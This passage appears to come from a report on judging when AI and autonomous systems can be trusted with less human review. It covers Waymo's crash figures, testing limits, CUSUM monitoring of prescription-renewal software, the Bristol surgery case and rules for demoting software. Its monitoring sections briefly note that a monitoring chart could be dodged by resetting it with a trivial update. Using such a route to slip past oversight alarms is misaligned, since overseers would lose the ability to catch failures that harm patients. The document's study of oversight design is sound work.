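| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test would need 8.8 billion miles because about 96 deaths would occur over that distance, and an estimate based on fewer deaths would be less precise. No company could run such a test before releasing its cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

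### What Waymo's driverless miles show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND figure, but the cars drove these miles after Waymo had removed the safety driver, so the company couldn't have used them to decide whether to do so.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply these approximate counts:

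| Crashes involving | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three is a small count, but the 95 percent upper bound on the expected number is only 7.75, which is 87 percent below 58. Other studies reached similar conclusions. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed analysis of about 56 million driverless miles that found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

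The size of the reduction depends on the comparison. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard. Waymo's results exclude freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Analysts also object that the cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

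The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers would have been fatal. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would then average about 5.8 fatal crashes. It would have three or fewer about 17 percent of the time, and one or none about 2 percent of the time. The evidence would therefore be much stronger if only one of Waymo's three serious crashes killed someone than if all three did.

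Comparing Waymo's mileage with RAND's 275 million miles doesn't settle the question either. The RAND figure uses a national death rate that includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. It also measures deaths per mile, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes. The unit matters because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles were involved in crashes per million miles. Comparing a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the first figure would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

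### What companies used instead

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020. That is about 7 percent of the RAND figure. In October of that year, Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public in the Phoenix area. For that decision, it had to rely mostly on evidence other than a count of deaths.

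One candidate is the takeover rate, or how often the safety driver takes control. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical models to the trend in Waymo's takeovers over 51 months. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasts from such models help a company plan its testing but can't support a claim of safety.

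Drivers take over when they guess that something is about to go wrong, so the takeover rate depends on the driver as well as the software, just as any reviewer's rate of intervention depends partly on the reviewer. A company can lower the rate by choosing easier roads or telling drivers to wait longer before they step in. The rate also combines very different problems. Two cars might each need one takeover every 10,000 miles, one because it gets stuck behind parked vans and the other because it fails to detect pedestrians at night.

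Engineers can separate these problems by simulating what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. They start from the sensor record just before the takeover and let the software continue. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe work by Schwall and colleagues that did this with public-road data and also modelled how other road users might have responded. Simulation is necessary because, as Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was needed.

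But the result depends on how the simulation models everyone else on the road. Suppose drivers take over from the software 1,000 times in a million miles, and the simulation predicts that five of those events would otherwise have ended in a crash. If other drivers react more slowly in reality than in the simulation and the true number is 15, the software is three times as dangerous as the company believes. Collecting more takeovers wouldn't reveal that error, because the company would evaluate them all with the same model.

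The company also needs to record what kind of mistake the software made. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, braking needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. If the company logs only "four failures", an analyst has to guess how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even analysts who try to be cautious with such data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

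Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids fatal human mistakes, but the test can't reveal crashes that only software would cause, because it included only crashes that humans had.

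Companies combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it groups possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each group and assesses the evidence before deployment. It evaluates every new software release against such criteria. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version, and states that each version needs some road testing.

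A safety case can include what a count leaves out, such as tests of the brakes or the reason a known fault can't recur. Its weakness is that the company usually writes the argument and chooses the criteria. A reader should check whether it states which results would have stopped the release, and whether the company set those limits before it had the results.

Other companies removed the driver in Texas, which set no minimum test mileage at the time. Aurora, a trucking company, completed a safety case and began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks, although Aurora said safety didn't require one. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one. Starting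 with a few cars limits the harm from an unknown fault, but a rare fault then takes longer to appear.

### California's permit stages

California sets a minimum mileage for each stage of testing autonomous vehicles. Under the current rules, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Automotive Fleet gives the minimum for each stage as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

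Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that heavy trucks were previously ineligible for any permit. They now need to drive a million miles in total before deployment. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says that 200,000 of those miles must be in California. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says that companies may drive up to 400,000 miles elsewhere, which is consistent with the other figures if that limit applies to each stage separately.

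These minimums are far too small to test for deaths. If a car drives 50,000 miles without killing anyone, the upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 5,500 times the human rate. After 500,000 miles, the bound is still about 550 times the human rate. Even for ordinary crashes, 50,000 miles is a weak test. At the RAND report's rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a human driver would have a 9 percent chance of crashing in that distance. A car that crashes ten times as often would still have a 39 percent chance of finishing without a crash.

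The mileage can still expose a very poor system and provide material for the safety case, so it works much like a surgical minimum. The decision to promote depends on how officials judge the rest of the evidence. Covington notes that the department may revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. Manufacturers must also apply to modify their permits when they make certain changes, which lets the state check whether the old evidence still applies.

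### Why more testing soon stops helping

Aircraft engineers had met this problem decades earlier. Civil aviation required critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

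Some failure rates are too low for any test to confirm. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

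The target for cars is easier. At 25 miles an hour, the RAND calculation's death rate is about one per 3.7 million hours of human driving, or some 270 times the rate allowed in aviation. Because of that difference and the size of its fleet, Waymo could drive the miles the calculation required within a few years of removing the drivers from its cars.

Developers might hope to avoid such long tests by finding and fixing faults, then projecting the improvement forward. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system to see how well this works:

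| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the software became less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Most of the models used for such forecasts also ignore the risk that a repair adds a new fault.

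Butler and Finelli found the same limit in a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six versions. If the program kept improving that quickly, developers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if they could test a thousand times faster than the program normally runs.

If engineers add a second or third system to catch the first one's mistakes, they have to measure how often the systems fail together, and that rate is also too low to test. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and a vote among them produces a wrong answer only if at least two fail together. If their failures are independent, the chance of a wrong answer is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or roughly one in 100 million for an hour with one run per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence,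 the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

Driverless cars often have a separate monitor that can stop the vehicle if the main software plans something dangerous. If developers train both on the same data, both may miss the same unusual pedestrian. A simple monitor that works differently is less likely to share the main software's mistakes, though its reliability is also hard to prove when failures are rare.

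### Combining prior evidence with a clean record

Evidence from design, simulation and earlier products can reduce the amount of testing needed. An assessor can use this evidence without inventing a complete prior by applying conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior that fits a few stated beliefs. The cautious figures for the reactor software came from this method.

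Zhao and colleagues start with an engineering goal, *g*, which is a failure rate well below the one the assessor needs to rule out, *p*. The assessor states a probability, θ, that the system has met the goal. If there are no failures, the least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at *g* and the rest just above *p*. In other words, a good system is only just good enough to meet the goal, and a bad system is only just bad enough to be unacceptable, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the system is acceptable is at least:

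θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For example, suppose a committee is 80 percent sure that some prescription software fails at most once in 1,000 renewals, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it fails less than once in 100. After 173 clean renewals, 0.999¹⁷³ is 0.841 and 0.99¹⁷³ is 0.176. The probability is:

(0.8 × 0.841) / (0.8 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.176) = 0.95

The zero-failure formula would require 299. The saving depends entirely on the committee's initial confidence:

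| Initial confidence that the goal is met | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, a committee that starts out 95 percent sure doesn't need a test at all. That is a reason for caution, because even the least favourable prior can't correct an overconfident θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. For a new kind of AI there may be no such systems, so a company that sets θ at 90 percent could be doing little more than guessing.

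For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set a goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that a car meets this goal would need 69 million miles without a death to become 95 percent sure that the car is no worse than a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10 percent sure would need 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

In the prescription example, suppose the committee believes that no software could fail less than once in 100,000 renewals. A single failure would then raise the total number of cases it needs from 173 to 845. After a failure, the least favourable prior moves the good systems to that limit, because a failure is most surprising from a nearly perfect system. That prior may be too harsh, since few people would expect every good system to be nearly perfect. But the committee hasn't stated any belief that rules it out,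 and it would have to justify one to get a lower number.

The method can also carry evidence over to a new version, but a small doubt about the update can cancel the benefit of a long record. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the other figures stay the same. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, 19 million if the assessor is 99 percent sure, and 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent sure. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor was 90 percent sure that the old version met the goal but has no such direct belief about the new one.

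A company could also release its system in steps. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. At each step, the assessor calculates a conservative probability that the vehicles will get through the next period without a failure. The company keeps the fleet small at first, and safe operation then justifies a larger fleet or a longer period. This limits how many people depend on the claim that the system is safe while there is little evidence for it, but it doesn't prove in advance that the failure rate is tiny.

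### Whether near-misses predict disasters

Minor crashes and near-misses are common enough to count. In the 1930s the insurance researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major workplace injury there were about 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. If such ratios were stable, a company could use events that happen every week to estimate its rate of deaths.

Waymo's figures for human drivers give this idea some support:

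| Area | Injury crashes per million miles | Serious or fatal crashes per million miles | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.15 | 6% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.22 | 3% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.39 | 6% |

The areas rank in the same order on both measures, so someone who knew only the injury crashes could have ranked them by serious crashes. There is also evidence linking crashes to near-misses that cause no damage. The 100-Car study, which filmed American drivers in the early 2000s, recorded 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes. Feng Guo and colleagues later found a strong relationship between how often near-crashes and crashes happened, although risk estimates based on near-crashes were biased.

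The proportion of injury crashes that are serious changes when software drives. Only three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were serious, or 1.6 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for human drivers. An analyst who applied the human figure would have predicted about ten. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Waymo counts any alleged injury. Here the error would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were, but another system could have few minor crashes and an occasional catastrophic one, which would make it look safer than it is.

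The mix of crashes changed too. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. In 41 percent of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Because so many of the collisions were this minor, the total is a poor guide to the risk of death.

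In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An inquiry found that the company had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from an overfilled tower of fuel, so preventing them did little to prevent the explosion.

Software may be especially prone to this. Littlewood and Strigini explain that digital systems fail when a specific, non-obvious combination of events occurs, whereas a mechanical part often fails under too much stress. A bridge may creak before it collapses, but a program can handle a million inputs perfectly and fail completely on the next, without ever having had a near-miss.

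A near-miss is therefore most informative when it has the same cause as the feared disaster. A car that repeatedly brakes late for pedestrians is likely to hit one eventually, so the company should keep the safety driver however few people the car has hurt so far. The absence of late braking is much weaker evidence that the car is safe, because it might still fail to recognise someone in an unusual costume. In prescription renewal, a reviewer who often has to ask for a missing kidney test has found a likely cause of serious harm. Fewer needless escalations wouldn't make that harm less likely.

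## Monitoring after promotion and taking autonomy back

Software may pass a promotion test by luck. It may also get worse later, because a drug database goes out of date or a different kind of patient starts using the service. The committee therefore has to decide how many cases people will keep reviewing, what result will bring back full review, and who would do that review.

### What a smaller sample costs

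Suppose renewal software fails 1 percent of the time when the committee promotes it, and the rate later jumps to 5 percent. Physicians review a random 10 percent of its renewals and enter the results on Page's CUSUM chart. For these two rates, each failure adds 1.609 to the score and each success subtracts 0.0412. The limit is 4. After the jump, the score rises by an average of:

0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413 per reviewed case

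It therefore reaches the limit after roughly 4/0.0413 = 97 reviewed cases. With a 10 percent sample, the software has by then handled about 970 renewals and got 48 of them wrong. Reviewers have seen about five of those mistakes. (An exact calculation, which allows for the barrier at zero and for the last failure overshooting the limit, gives 87 reviewed cases. The simpler figure is close enough for planning.)

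The expected number of failures before the alarm is about 4.85 divided by the share of cases reviewed. That is about 5 failures with full review, 97 with a 5 percent sample and 485 with a 1 percent sample. Going from full review to half saves 500 reviews in every 1,000 cases and adds about 5 failures. Going from 10 percent to 5 percent saves only 50 reviews and adds about 48 failures. This is a good reason to reduce review in steps and to stop reducing it early. A committee that will accept at most 20 failures before an alarm should review at least about 24 percent of cases.

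Physicians can review a larger share of renewals for the most dangerous drugs. If 4 percent of 1,000 renewals are for anticoagulants, a 10 percent random sample includes only about four of those 40. Reviewing all 40 and 5 percent of the rest takes 88 reviews instead of 100.

Smaller declines can cause more failures because they take longer to detect. If the failure rate rises only to 2 percent, the same chart needs about 520 reviewed cases on average to raise an alarm. By then the software has failed about 104 times, more than twice as many as after the jump to 5 percent. Inattentive reviewers also delay detection. If they notice only 60 percent of failures, the chart detects the jump to 5 percent only after about 212 reviewed cases and 106 failures.

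A lower limit brings the alarm forward but causes more false ones:

| Limit | Reviewed cases between false alarms | Reviewed cases before a true alarm | Failures by then, 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,130 | 73 | 36 |
| 4 | 3,450 | 97 | 48 |
| 5 | 10,400 | 121 | 61 |

Raising the limit by one cuts false alarms to about a third and allows about 12 more failures. This is usually worthwhile because people who have investigated several false alarms will be slow to act on a real one.

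### Why volume cuts both ways

With a fixed sampling rate and limit, the number of failures before the alarm doesn't depend on how busy the service is. A busy service just reaches the alarm sooner. But this assumes that reviewers judge each sampled case immediately. If their verdicts arrive a week late, the software goes on failing for that week:

| Renewals a day | Time to the alarm | Failures by then | Extra failures if verdicts take a week |
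|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 days | 48 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 23 hours | 48 | 350 |
| 50,000 | 28 minutes | 48 | 17,500 |

Sample size matters most for a small clinic, but for a national service it matters less than how quickly someone reviews the sample and switches the software off.

Reviewing 10 percent of 50,000 daily renewals would also mean 5,000 reviews a day, which few organisations would pay for. Many would instead review a fixed number each day. With 20 reviews a day, the alarm would take about five days to go off, whatever the volume. In that time, software that handles 200 renewals a day would make about 48 mistakes, and software that handles 50,000 would make about 12,000.

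An organisation that did carry out 5,000 reviews a day would get a false alarm more than once a day at a limit of 4. To have only about one a year, it would need a limit of around 10, and a true alarm would then come after about 120 failures. A limit that suits a surgeon, who may take decades to do 3,450 operations, can be useless for software that does more reviews than that in a day.

### The children's heart surgery deaths at Bristol

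The public inquiry into deaths at the Bristol Royal Infirmary estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery there than would have died at a typical English unit. It also found that when people raised concerns, it took years for anyone to take them seriously.

No single year's figures made the problem obvious. In the unit's report for 1987, mortality in this age group was 26.5 percent, against 21.8 percent nationally in the preceding years, and the Bristol Inquiry saw little cause for concern in this. In 1991, 14 of 46 children died, according to a chronology in the inquiry's *Final Report*. If the national rate was still 21.8 percent, an average unit would have had a year at least that bad about 11 percent of the time, so one such year among a dozen units would be unremarkable.

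A running record, such as a risk-adjusted CUSUM, would have been more informative. Suppose the baseline death rate was 21.8 percent and the CUSUM was set to detect doubled odds of death, with a limit of 4. If the odds had doubled, it would signal after about 79 operations, or less than two years at 46 operations a year.

*Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) later examined when control charts could have shown a problem. These charts compare each hospital with the average and flag those more than three standard deviations away. Bristol was within the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and crossed them only in the last period, from 1991 to March 1995. A different hospital had too many deaths in 1984–87. For Bristol, the charts therefore don't support the paper's statement that such monitoring could have provided a basis for action in 1987.

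Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that a version of Wald's test could have signalled after the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out, which is a later and more convincing date. They also applied it to data on the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of them. The alarm would have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data and on which doctors they compared him with. A committee that doesn't choose its comparison until after promotion could likewise delay an alarm by years.

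People at Bristol had noticed the problem without a chart. The anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin became worried soon after he arrived in September 1988, because operations took much longer than at his previous hospital. In November 1991 a letter to the trust's chief executive reported dissatisfaction across the region with the unit's "quality of performance". Outside action came only in 1998. A better chart might have strengthened Bolsin's case, but it would have saved children only if someone had been required to act on it.

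### Watching established doctors

A national alarm system for English hospitals grew out of the statistical work for the Bristol Inquiry. Each month, a group at Imperial College London runs CUSUM charts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts. Soon after it began in 2007, the system helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

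In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) studied what happened after the system's alerts. The group sets each chart's limit so that an acceptable hospital has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year. There are so many charts that this still produces about 17 false alarms a year. Up to 19 percent of the 255 alerts from 2011 to 2013 may therefore have been due to chance. The hospital receives a letter about three months after its deaths cross the limit, and the regulator typically finishes its inquiry at about nine months. In nine months, software handling 1,000 renewals a day at a 5 percent failure rate would make about 13,700 mistakes.

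Deaths fell after the alerts, by 61 percent relative to what patients' risks predicted. But much of the fall came too early for the letter to have caused it. In the three months up to an alert, the average group had 3.8 deaths a month, with 2.0 expected. In the next three months, when most hospitals had not yet received the letter, the average was 2.5 a month. Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves. The rest of the early fall may be regression to the mean. An alert is most likely after an unusually bad run, and the next few months will tend to look better even if nobody changes anything.

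American hospitals monitor clinicians through ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE), which follows the focused evaluation of a new privilege. The Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* requires a review of each clinician's data at least every 12 months. The hospital must decide whether to continue, limit or revoke each privilege, and it can order another focused evaluation if it finds a problem.

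This is a sound way to withdraw autonomy in principle, but many hospitals don't collect data that could reveal poor performance. Three of the ten failings that Vargas lists for 2025 concern ongoing evaluation. Surveyors found hospitals that judged anaesthetists, psychiatrists and radiologists by the same generic measures, such as how promptly they completed records. Others relied on a department chief's opinion or had no data when a privilege came up for renewal. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* presents one hospital's programme as a model, but even that programme includes timely record completion among its general measures, though clinical chiefs add others for each specialty. Response time and patient satisfaction would be just as easy to collect for an AI system, and would reveal just as little about wrong decisions.

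Better measures wouldn't help much if there are too few cases. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined the death rates that England publishes for individual surgeons. The median bowel-cancer surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and about 3 percent of patients died within 90 days. If a surgeon's true death rate were three times that, the published figures would have only a 20 percent chance of showing it. A 90 percent chance would require more than 200 operations. Deaths in thyroid surgery are so rare that a surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a whole career to reveal a death rate five times the usual one. All but one of the surgeons in the six specialties studied had acceptable results, but Harrison and colleagues rightly warn that this is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

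Pooling cases works better. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a sequential test to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, roughly 270 per hospital each year. The test flagged all five yearly hospital results that the state's public reports had identified as outliers, and only one of the other 80. Both methods relied on deaths, so their agreement doesn't show that either one identified bad care.

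Waiting for the annual total also wastes time. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a risk-adjusted CUSUM because it detects changes better than pooled comparisons or the running charts of observed and expected deaths that many hospitals use. British children's heart units now monitor deaths in near real time, and *Risk Models for Monitoring Postoperative Complication Rates After Paediatric Cardiac Surgery* describes this as helpful to clinical teams.

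Software can accumulate the case numbers that surgeons lack if the hospitals using it share their results. If 20 hospitals run the same version and each acts only on its own chart, the software could make about 48 mistakes at each hospital, or 960 in all, before every hospital had responded. A shared chart would signal after about 48 mistakes in total. Each hospital still needs its own chart, because a fault in one hospital's data feed would barely affect the shared score.

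### Automatic demotion

At Bristol, people argued for years about whether the evidence was strong enough to act on. A committee can avoid that argument by deciding before promotion what will happen after each kind of warning. For renewal software, the rules might be:

| Warning | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The shared chart reaches its limit | Full review everywhere for the affected group of drugs |
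| One hospital's chart reaches its limit | Full review at that hospital |
| A panel confirms a grave failure | Full review of similar cases until someone finds the cause |
| Reviewers fall more than two days behind | Fewer renewals without review until they catch up |
| The developer changes the software without notice | Return to the previous version |

After a grave failure, the system loses autonomy only for similar cases, because a high-volume service will have some grave failures even at the accepted rate. If the committee accepts one in 100,000 renewals, a service with a million renewals a year will have about ten a year. Withdrawing all autonomy after each one would in effect mean never granting it.

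The committee should demote the software before investigating an alarm. In the earlier cost example, a review cost $5 and an average failure $450. At those costs, software that handles 1,000 renewals a day and fails 5 percent of the time causes $22,500 of damage a day, while full review costs $5,000. A false alarm wastes a few days of review. Hospitals have good reason to be slower to suspend surgeons, because a suspension can end a career and the hospital may not be able to undo the damage. Demoting software doesn't carry that risk, although patients may have to wait longer while physicians check its work.

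The company shouldn't run the investigation alone, since it loses money every day the software is under review. Hospitals have a similar conflict of interest. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* reports a survey in which 62 percent of physicians said hospitals applied focused evaluations inconsistently, and one commented that the doctors who brought in the most money were never reported. The survey was small and probably attracted people with grievances. England divides the work more sensibly. Imperial College runs the charts, the hospital investigates its own cases, and the regulator decides whether the response was good enough.

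Mohammed and colleagues suggest that investigators look at data collection, the mix of patients, facilities and quality of care. For software, investigators should first have a panel confirm the recorded failures, then check whether the reviewers, the patients, the drug database or the software has changed. The decline most likely began soon after the chart's score was last at zero, so investigators can use that point as a rough date for the change.

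Someone also has to look for the patients harmed before the alarm. In the first example, about 870 renewals since the jump went unreviewed, and about 44 of them were wrong. Checking them all would cost about $4,400 and give the investigators many more examples of the fault.

### What the system must show to return

Before restoring autonomy, the company should explain what went wrong and show that the repaired software handles the failed cases correctly. The software should then pass a new promotion test, such as the earlier plan that allows four failures in 181 cases. Better results after demotion aren't enough to restore autonomy, because regression to the mean would produce them anyway.

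If nobody finds a cause, the alarm may have been false, and the same test is a reasonable way to find out. But the committee should limit the number of attempts. With three attempts, software that still fails 5 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of regaining autonomy. The committee should also keep the earlier failures on file, as Littlewood and Wright did for the reactor software. A second demotion for the same fault could lead to permanent review for that group of drugs.

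### New versions of the software

Developers update AI systems far more often than the systems fail badly enough to be demoted, and each update raises the question of whether the old record still counts. Restarting the record every time would be safest, but it would discourage companies from fixing known faults. Letting every new version inherit the record would make the promotion test meaningless.

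A committee can often settle this by running both versions on old cases and reviewing only those where their decisions differ. Suppose the old version fails 1 percent of the time and the two versions disagree on 100 of 10,000 old cases. Reviewers find the old version wrong in 40 of the 100 and the new one wrong in 60. The new failure rate is then:

1% + (60 − 40)/10,000 = 1.2%

This takes 100 reviews and puts no patient at risk. Even before the reviews, the committee knows that the new version failed in at most 100 more of the old cases than the old version did, so its failure rate on those cases is at most 2 percent.

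The method works only if the old cases contain all the information the new version would have had. If the new version asks patients different questions, nobody knows how they would have answered, so the company needs new supervised cases. It also needs them if it replaces the underlying model, adds drugs to the list or lowers the threshold for approving a renewal without a physician. To prevent the bio-creep described earlier, the committee should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally promoted.

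The FDA handles some updates to medical AI through predetermined change control plans. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

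The main advantage of such a plan is that the manufacturer commits to a test before it knows whether the update will pass. A hospital committee could demand the same for software the FDA doesn't review. The plan suits changes a company can describe in advance, such as retraining the same model on recent cases. Switching to another supplier's base model is a much poorer fit, because nobody can list beforehand how its behaviour will differ.

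An update also shouldn't reset the monitoring chart to zero. If the score stood at 3.5, a company would then be able to avoid an imminent alarm by releasing a trivial change. The committee could start the new version at the old score or at 2, whichever is higher. Starting at 2 instead of zero would cut the average wait for a true alarm by about a third, to 60 reviewed cases, and would make false alarms only slightly more common.

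### Whether people can take the work back

All these rules work only if physicians can resume the work, and a Polish study from 2025 raised doubts about that. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues examined 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

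Nobody assigned the procedures at random, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain part of the fall. A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

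| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also gave these doctors no measurable benefit while they had it, so they may never have depended on it.

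Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with computer-aided detection had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six endoscopists.

In all these studies, doctors still performed the colonoscopies themselves and the AI only pointed out possible polyps. Physicians whose software renews prescriptions on its own may go months without renewing one themselves, so the studies probably understate how much skill they could lose. New physicians who start with such software might never learn the task.

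A hospital may also no longer have enough physicians to return to full review, even if its rules require it. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 renewals a day takes 33 hours of work, or more than four full-time physicians. A hospital that has let those physicians go will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

The committee could therefore give physicians a random 5 percent of renewals to decide without the software. This would keep the physicians in practice and give the hospital a current human failure rate to compare with the software's. The hospital could also occasionally switch the software off for a day to see whether the staff can cope. If they can't, it needs another fallback, such as the last version that worked properly or the short emergency refills that Utah pharmacists can already give. It should arrange the fallback before promotion, because patients will still need their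 tablets if the software has to be withdrawn.
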